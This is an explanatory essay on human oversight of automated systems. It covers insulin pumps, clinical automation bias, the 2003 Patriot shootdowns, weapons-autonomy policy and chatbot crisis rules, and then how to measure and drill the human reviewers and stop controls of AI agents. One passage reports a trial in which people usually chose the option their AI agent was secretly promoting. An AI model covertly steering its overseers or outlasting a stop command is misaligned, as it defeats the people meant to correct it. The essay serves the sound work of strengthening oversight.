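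Insulin pump designers therefore can't rely on a quick takeover. If Tandem's Control-IQ system receives no sensor readings for 20 minutes, it stops adjusting the flow, and the pump returns to the rate in the patient's stored profile. Medtronic's older MiniMed 670G hands over control more gradually. If the software has delivered its maximum for four hours or its minimum for two and a half, the pump switches to a fixed, cautious rate and prompts the patient for a fingertip blood test. If the patient doesn't respond, it switches to their manual settings within 90 minutes.

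These handovers work because the patient can tolerate the fallback for hours and doesn't have to respond within seconds. They cover faults the pump can detect, such as a lost signal. A sensor that reports a falsely high reading is more dangerous, because the software may respond with more insulin and the screen will look normal. In that case, dose limits have to protect the patient. Control-IQ, for example, gives at most one automatic correction dose an hour, and each dose is only 60% of the calculated amount.

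A pump that hands back control too readily may also lead patients to abandon automatic mode and lose protection that would have helped them at night. Lal and colleagues (2019), in *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, followed 79 people who started using the 670G's automatic mode. Within a year, 26 had stopped using it, most of them because of problems with the sensor.

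### Doctors who follow wrong advice

A doctor's override protects the patient only if the doctor notices that the advice is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half the physicians were given sound recommendations, and the other half were given recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

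The training hadn't made these physicians immune, although without an untrained group the trial can't show whether it helped.

The mammogram experiment that the EDPS cites found a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the 27 radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions, which built their trust, and then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

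Experience helped there, and its benefit may be larger than those figures. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation with 20 trainee radiologists in which the odds of automation bias were about 91% lower at the higher level of training. The result needs confirmation because the effect is so large and the sample so small, and the trainees read text descriptions instead of images.

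Most such experiments give doctors a complete case and time to think. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, AI made suggestions by voice while physicians were still questioning a simulated patient, and the study also found a sign of overreliance. Advice at that stage could also influence which questions the doctor asks, so evidence against a wrong suggestion might never come up.

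In all these studies the researchers chose the errors or simulated the patients, so the results suggest what happens when a product misleads a doctor, but not how often real products do. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, adds that people defer more to software when its output is harder to verify. Time pressure makes verification harder, so the override is probably weakest in emergencies. It will still work against obvious failures, such as a report on the wrong patient. To guard against a plausible but wrong diagnosis, the hospital needs accurate software and a workflow whose first automatic step, such as moving a scan up the queue, is harmless if mistaken.

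### Why hospitals plan the shutdown before launch

If individual doctors miss a decline in the software's performance, someone else has to be able to switch it off for everyone. Health-system IT leaders, including Hasan Ahmad of Parkview Health, now want an AI tool's kill switch designed before launch, according to *The AI 'kill switch' is becoming a design requirement at health systems* (Bruce, 2026).

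In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off alerts from its sepsis-prediction model because the pandemic had changed the mix of patients and the model was producing spurious alarms, according to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021). In a study of 24 US hospitals (Wong and colleagues, 2021), daily alerts from the same kind of model rose by 43% in the first weeks of the pandemic, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Michigan had a clinical AI committee that could decide to turn off the alerts. A hospital without one would have had to work out during the emergency who was allowed to do that and what nurses should do instead.

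A shutdown plan for the head-scan software would name the person on duty who is authorized to stop it and the figures that would justify stopping it, such as a sudden fall in the share of scans it flags. It would also describe how staff will sort the scans by hand and how many radiologists that takes. The hospital should rehearse the plan, because staff who have never worked without the software may be slow at sorting by hand. If the plan requires three radiologists at night and the hospital has only one, it is better to find out before buying the software.

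The plan also needs people willing to use it. The American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026) states, "Governance that can't say no isn't governance." It describes autonomy as a dial and says oversight groups should meet often enough to keep pace with the technology. Even weekly meetings are too slow for a shutdown decision, so the group has to delegate it to someone on shift.

### The Patriot cases of 2003

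Air defence allows less time for decisions than almost any hospital application, and both delays and mistakes can kill. The US Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and classifies them. It can fire with an operator's approval or, in automatic mode, by itself. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to base. The UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary (2004) found that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria for that class were very broad, and the descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's identification transponder probably wasn't working. The battery also lacked its own communications equipment, which made it harder for the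 crew to learn what aircraft were nearby.

The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. They were fully trained, but their training had focused on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms. According to the ministry, if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But if the target had been a missile, waiting could have killed them.

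On 2 April, a Patriot system misread the track of a US Navy Hornet as a ballistic missile and shot the aircraft down. Scharre (2018) recounts in *Army of None* that after the Tornado, the batteries kept their launchers on standby so that they wouldn't fire by themselves. When the false track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, intending to prepare for a decision on whether to fire. The system was still in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

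A person had approved the shot that killed the Tornado's crew. In the Hornet's case, the safeguard was a standby setting, which failed because its users didn't foresee what releasing it would do. A control that switches a system from "hold" to "fire" in one step should show that effect before anyone uses it.

A 2005 US Defense Science Board report found that the Patriot system operated largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust the software, an approach suited to heavy missile attacks. But Iraq fired few missiles, while the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties. Even a very low error rate is dangerous when almost everything in the sky is friendly. If five batteries saw each of those flights and the software misread one track in 100,000 (both figures are invented), there would be about two false targets.

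The board wanted more operator involvement and control, and better identification of aircraft. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who studied the shootings, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that a person at the console isn't enough without the expertise to question the machine. I find his argument more persuasive than the case for a simple return to manual firing, since a person had approved the shot at the Tornado. Narrower criteria for what counts as a missile, a link to the wider air picture and automatic bans on firing into known flight corridors would all work before the minute begins.

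### The US directive and "meaningful human control"

The 2023 version of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each shot. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention.

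The directive requires a weapon to complete an engagement within the time and area that the commander intended, or else end it or seek further input from the operator. The interface must be understandable to trained operators, show the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. For weapons that work under an operator's supervision, the operator must be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Article 14 of the AI Act has no such timing condition, though the directive doesn't specify a time limit and leaves the military to decide what damage is unacceptable.

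The directive normally requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before development and again before use, but it exempts some supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against very fast or numerous attacks. The FDA does almost the reverse by removing an exemption from regulation for software used in urgent decisions. The military exemption is understandable because such weapons mostly fire at incoming missiles, and the alternative is to be hit. But the Patriot cases involved this kind of defence, so the exemption relies heavily on ordinary testing.

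Many governments and campaigners want a stronger standard, "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British organisation Article 36 introduced in 2013. They disagree about what it requires:

| Position | What a person must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| International Committee of the Red Cross (2021) | Limit targets, area, duration and scale, supervise the weapon, and be able to intervene and switch it off in time | Before and during use |
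| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) | Ensure that the weapon responds to the relevant human reasons, and that someone who understands it is answerable for the result | Mostly in design and planning |
| United States | Exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force | Depends on the weapon |

US officials object that an operator may control every function of a weapon without exercising judgement, approving its recommendations by reflex. That objection is sound. In *'Lavender'* (2024), the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham quoted intelligence officers who said they had spent about 20 seconds on each target that an AI system proposed in Gaza, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said its analysts had to examine each target independently.

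But the objection also applies to the American phrase, because a 20-second approval could pass as "appropriate" unless someone specifies what the judgement must involve. The dispute matters most for planned strikes, where hours are often available and requiring independent evidence adds little burden. Defence against incoming missiles leaves no time for reflection, whatever the wording, so people exercise control by deciding beforehand where, when and at what the system may fire.

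In November 2026, President Trump and President Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026). According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

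An earlier agreement, from November 2024, was narrower and firmer: President Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's written account of their meeting. The new formula covers far more decisions, but "involved" could describe anything from a commander who studies the evidence to a crew member who presses a button within a minute. The formula constrains very little until the two governments write down which decisions they mean and what the person must be able to do.

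### When a chatbot's user is in crisis

A chatbot conversation leaves more time to intervene than a missile does, but the harm can be just as irreversible. If software detects that a user is talking about suicide, a trained person could take over the conversation. China came close to requiring such takeovers.

In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users (*国家互联网信息办公室就《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见*, 2025). If a user explicitly raised suicide or self-harm, Article 11 required a person to take over the conversation and the provider to promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

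The final rules, in force since 15 July 2026, don't require a person to take over. In the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services*, Article 13 now requires the provider to take "necessary intervention measures such as providing corresponding assistance" and to contact the guardian or emergency contact promptly. The accompanying commentary lists the takeover duty among the requirements regulators removed. City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), has the same Article 13 and no takeover duty. A provider may still choose to have staff take over.

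The final text goes further in another respect. The draft required emergency contacts only for minors and older users, whereas Article 12 now tells providers to obtain information such as a guardian or emergency contact from users in general. But an emergency contact isn't an operator, and may be asleep, may not know what to say, or in some families may be part of the problem. "Promptly" also sets no time limit. The penalty is small for a large company. Where a violation endangers life or health and harm results, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan, or about $15,000 to $30,000, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

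The rules are also narrow in scope. They cover "sustained emotional interaction" and exclude services such as customer support and work assistants, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). Someone in despair may well confide in whichever chatbot is already open, including one that the rules exclude.

Geopolitechs interprets the change as pragmatic, and staffing may be one reason for it. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people. If a person took over one conversation with each of them for half an hour, these conversations would take 600,000 hours a week, or 20,000 trained staff each spending 30 hours on them. Companion services in China are smaller, but the proportion of their users in distress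 could be higher.

Detection is not enough without intervention, however. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in 2025, allege in a lawsuit that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, but no safeguard ended the conversations or alerted his parents. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. If the allegation is correct, the flags, like Knight Capital's $2 million limit, were not connected to any control.

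California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires a protocol that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. It doesn't require a human to take over the conversation. A referral takes almost no resources and reaches everyone the software detects, but it relies on users to contact the service themselves, which they may be unable to do.

A more workable duty would combine the two. The software would immediately stop any harmful line of conversation, stay in contact with the user and offer a direct connection to a trained person. Staff would review the most urgent conversations within a set number of minutes and decide whether to join, call the emergency contact or alert the emergency services. They should tell the user when a person joins, since some people talk to a chatbot because it isn't a person and may leave if they feel deceived. The provider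 would have to staff for the late evening and other busy periods, because after a 40-minute wait it could be too late to help.

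## How can an organisation show that its oversight works?

An organisation has to test the people responsible for oversight to show that they would act correctly and in time. Documents can only set out who should act. Examples include a chatbot provider's promise that trained staff will review urgent conversations within ten minutes, a hospital's plan for shutting down its scan software, and a completed template of the kind that Gaube and colleagues propose.

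### Why override counts prove little

The number of overrides is easy to collect but nearly useless by itself. Suppose three teams each review 10,000 actions by an AI agent and stop 300 of them:

| Team | Harmful actions | Harmful actions stopped | Harmless actions stopped | Harmful actions let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful team, fairly good agent | 250 | 240 | 60 | 10 |
| Inattentive team, poor agent | 1,000 | 240 | 60 | 760 |
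| Overcautious team, very good agent | 10 | 5 | 295 | 5 |

All three teams have an override rate of 3%. If a team's rate drops to 1% the following year, the agent may have improved or the team may have stopped reading.

Harmful actions that operators approve usually go unnoticed in normal work, because they look harmless until they do damage. An organisation can estimate their number by carefully rechecking a random sample of approved actions. Suppose operators correctly stopped 200 harmful actions and approved 9,700 others, and a recheck of 500 approvals finds five harmful ones. At that 1% rate, about 97 of all the approvals were harmful, so the operators stopped roughly 200 of 297 harmful actions, or 67%. Because the recheck found only five misses, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 86%.

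*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies keep similar records. A company would take a random sample of AI-generated work and record whether a person reviewed each item, how much AI helped with the review, how severe any defect was, and whether the defect was found during review, afterwards or only in production. Defects found after review are ones that the review missed, but the records leave out defects that nobody has found yet.

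### Four more useful measures

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of harmful actions that the operator refuses or orders to stop |
| False-alarm rate | Share of harmless actions that the operator wrongly stops |
| Slow response time | The 95th or 99th percentile of the time from the first visible sign to the operator's action |
| In-time rate | Share of interventions that take effect before the point of no return |

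The detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because anyone can detect every harmful action by stopping everything. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, combine the two in a standard index from signal detection theory:

*d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)*

Here *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. An operator who detects 50% of errors with a 5% false-alarm rate has a *d′* of about 1.6. If the same operator becomes more willing to refuse and the false-alarm rate rises to 20%, detection rises to 79%, but *d′* stays the same because the operator is no better at telling good from bad. In the approval-screen experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the pooled results give a *d′* of about 1.3 for the short description and 1.8 for the ledger. The ledger therefore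 seems to have improved people's judgement as well as making them refuse more.

A reported response time depends on which event ends the measurement. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) divides the delay into three parts: from the agent's action to a monitor's alert, from the alert to human review, and from the review to a fix. In one incident at OpenAI, the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the agent's run didn't end for another 2.5 hours. If a company reported only the time to first review, it would give a response time of 18 minutes for this incident, although the full intervention took nearly three hours.

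### Planted faults at airports

Bombs in hand luggage are so rare that airports can't use real cases to measure how well screeners detect them. Many therefore use threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. The software records whether the screener reports the threat. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum score must retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

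In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) found that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of the planted images. That is probably higher than their detection rate for real threats. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged about a third unrealistic. In some, a bomb seemed to pass through another object, and in others a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would leave it. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag. The scores are still useful for comparing screeners, because people who do well on planted images also tend to do well in a separate certification test.

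The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) also sends people with hidden weapons through checkpoints, which tests the whole search, not just the reading of an image. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by Congress's audit office, the TSA concluded in 2015 that the pass rates from one of these programmes had probably been too high. It hired a contractor to repeat tests independently. GAO also found that airports' planted-image data were incomplete for every year from 2009 to 2014 and the TSA had never analysed them nationally.

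More testing didn't solve the TSA's underlying problem. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the TSA, had run four covert tests since 2014 and was still finding "persistent and troubling problems" (DHS OIG, 2019). A later GAO audit, also titled *Aviation Security*, found that the TSA had become better at covert testing but that its process for fixing the weaknesses it found hadn't fully worked. By September 2018, the TSA had formally resolved none of the nine weaknesses it had identified since 2015. An organisation that plants faults therefore also needs someone with a deadline and a budget to fix what the tests reveal.

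### Planted faults for AI operators

For an AI agent, the planted fault could be a request to email raw invoice data to the outside auditor, shown among real requests. If the operator allows it, the program must block the email and tell the operator that it was a test. Gan and Gan recommend using new cases that independent experts have checked, including some without faults so that the test also measures false alarms.

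They also recommend testing people both with and without their usual automated checker. A team tested only with its tools switched on hasn't shown that it could take over from them. They cite a study of colonoscopies in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their hospitals introduced AI assistance and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something other than lost skill may explain the fall.

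US nuclear regulation requires both practice and testing. To keep an active licence, a reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. Operators must also take an operating test and practise specified emergencies every year, using a simulator for the emergencies if necessary. An operator who has worked too few shifts must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Gan and Gan suggest similar rules for people who check AI, with the minimum practice depending on how many errors they have to catch.

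AI companies have let outsiders plant flaws to test their automated monitors, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers. At Anthropic, these reviewers read about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts that the monitors flag each week. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the share of planted flaws that get past both the monitors and the reviewers. They would also plant flawed proposals for major decisions, such as whether to release a model, and count how many the responsible staff overrule. In a trial they cite, 86% of the time people chose the option that their AI agent was secretly promoting.

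### Drills and tests of the stop control

An unannounced drill tests the steps surrounding the individual judgement that a planted request tests. For example, the safety team could raise an alarm about a dummy account at three in the morning and time how long the person on call takes to answer, find the right control and get any permission they need. If the plan depends on a supplier, the drill should include calling them.

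The organisation should test the stop control on the live system, because a test copy may have different credentials and connections. For example, the team can give the agent a harmless task that writes the time to an outside system every second. An operator then stops the agent from a phone, and the last entry shows when the stop took effect. The team should repeat the test after the agent has scheduled a job or passed work to another agent. If entries keep appearing after the screen shows "stopped", the control has failed.

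A test needs more preparation when stopping the system could hurt someone. A hospital can switch off the AI that sorts head scans when extra radiologists are on duty. Tests that plant a fault in a car should be run in a simulator or on a closed track, never on a freeway.

### What sixty successful drills prove

Suppose operators catch the fault in all 60 drills. If their true miss rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

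*(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%*

Operators with a perfect score could therefore still miss about one fault in 20. A shortcut for this estimate, called the rule of three, is to divide 3 by the number of drills. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Result | Highest miss rate still compatible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| No misses in 3 drills | 63% |
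| No misses in 60 | 4.9% |
| 1 miss in 60 | 7.7% |
| No misses in 300 | 1.0% |
| No misses in 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row matters when a team shares the drills. If 20 operators face three drills each, the 60 results may be enough to estimate the team's average, but three results are almost useless for judging any one operator. Sixty drills that repeat the same fault on one afternoon are also weaker evidence than 60 drills with varied faults spread over several months.

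The same calculation applies to lateness. If all 60 responses arrived within the time budget, up to 5% of future ones could still be late.

Planted requests make larger samples practical. A team that answers 300 prompts a day, one in 100 of them planted, collects 60 results in 20 working days and 300 results in 100 working days. Noticing a gradual loss of skill would take much longer. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 faulty and 100 clean cases give a standard error of about 0.25 on a *d′* of 1.6. Using 400 clean cases reduces the error to 0.16.

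### Why test results can be too good

People who suspect a test pay more attention, so Pistillo and colleagues expect planted flaws to overstate how well people detect real ones. Planting also makes faults more common, which by itself helps people find them. Airports want that effect and keep it by planting images continuously. If a company plants faults for a month before an audit and then stops, its staff will soon be less attentive than they were when it measured them.

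Faults that nobody thought of planting are harder to allow for. The calculation above holds only if future faults resemble the planted ones, and no number of drills can test whether they will. Knight Capital's staff, for example, would probably not have thought of planting the reactivation of a function they had stopped using nine years earlier. Testers can reduce this problem by using real incidents from other organisations and by letting outsiders design some of the faults.

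Incentives can distort the results too. A manager whose bonus depends on the detection rate has a reason to choose easy faults or warn the team in advance. Operators who are punished for every miss may refuse anything unusual, which is another reason to count false alarms.

### Logging decisions without spying on operators

To calculate the four measures, an organisation needs a log of the exact screen the operator saw, when it appeared, which evidence they opened, what they decided and how many other requests were waiting. It also needs the time the intervention took effect, taken from the system the agent was acting on. If the log contains only "approved, 14:02", a reviewer can't tell whether the prompt displayed the dangerous part of the action.

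An employer could use the same log to rank operators by speed, which would encourage them to approve requests unread. It could also add cameras and heart monitors, but there is little reason to, since gaze and heart measures revealed little in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. A reasonable limit is to record operators' decisions but no physical data about them, delete the records after a set period and let only the safety team see individual results.

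Poor results still need consequences. American screeners who fail a covert test must stop that task immediately and retrain before returning to it. This protects passengers, and it is fair to the screeners if the same rule applies to everyone and they don't lose pay while retraining.

### Should companies publish the results?

Pistillo and colleagues point out that AI companies report on their internal oversight voluntarily and sporadically, and that each uses its own metrics. Governments therefore can't compare companies or see when reviewers are falling behind. Outsiders have the same difficulty with driverless cars, whose operators won't disclose how often remote staff intervene.

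The best argument for keeping detection scores secret comes from airport security. The TSA treats them as sensitive, and GAO left them out of its public report. The study *Can laptops be left inside passenger bags if motion imaging is used* reports only relative differences and effect sizes because the screeners' actual performance is confidential. An AI company could likewise argue that publishing miss rates for each type of fault would show attackers which malicious requests are most likely to get through.

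Companies may also worry about lawsuits and unfair comparisons. Comparisons can be unfair, because a company that misses 30% of subtle planted faults may have better oversight than one that misses 5% of obvious ones. But this is a reason to publish how the tests work along with the results. Details that would help an attacker can go to a regulator or an independent auditor. This worked to some extent at the TSA, where auditors with access to the secret figures could tell the public that the data were incomplete and some pass rates were too high.

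An independent audit can show that oversight works only if the auditors see the evidence they need. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the most extensive independent assessment of an AI company so far had most of its decisive evidence redacted, and a planned check on computing power for safety work was dropped midway.

### When the operator takes the blame

Nominal oversight turns operators into a "moral crumple zone", a term the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined for people who take the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it.

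In real cases, the operator and the organisation are often both at fault. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors declined to charge Uber. The NTSB blamed her inattention but also criticised the company, which had removed the second person from its test cars and rarely used its recordings to check on drivers. Better supervision might have revealed the problem before the crash.

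After a failure, the four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues suggest what investigators should ask and which records would help them:

| Question | Useful records |
|---|---|
| Could the operator have changed the outcome? | Tests of the control, and the time at which the intervention took effect |
| Could they have known about the danger? | The exact screen, including any delay or missing data |
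| Were they in a state to act? | Hours worked, requests waiting and time available |
| What did the employer reward? | Targets, instructions and its reaction to earlier overrides |

Investigators can also show the same screen to other trained operators, mixed in with ordinary cases and under the same time pressure. If most of them make the same mistake, the display or the workload probably caused it. In the Austin school bus case, investigators would give other remote assistants the images that the first one saw, without telling them what happened next.

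These records can count against an operator who was careless, but without them the employer's account may be the only one. The employer shouldn't be able to edit the log, and the operator should be able to get a copy. The log should also include the operator's warnings. If a radiologist wrote in March that she couldn't check forty scans a night and got no answer, it is much harder to blame her for missing a bleed in June.
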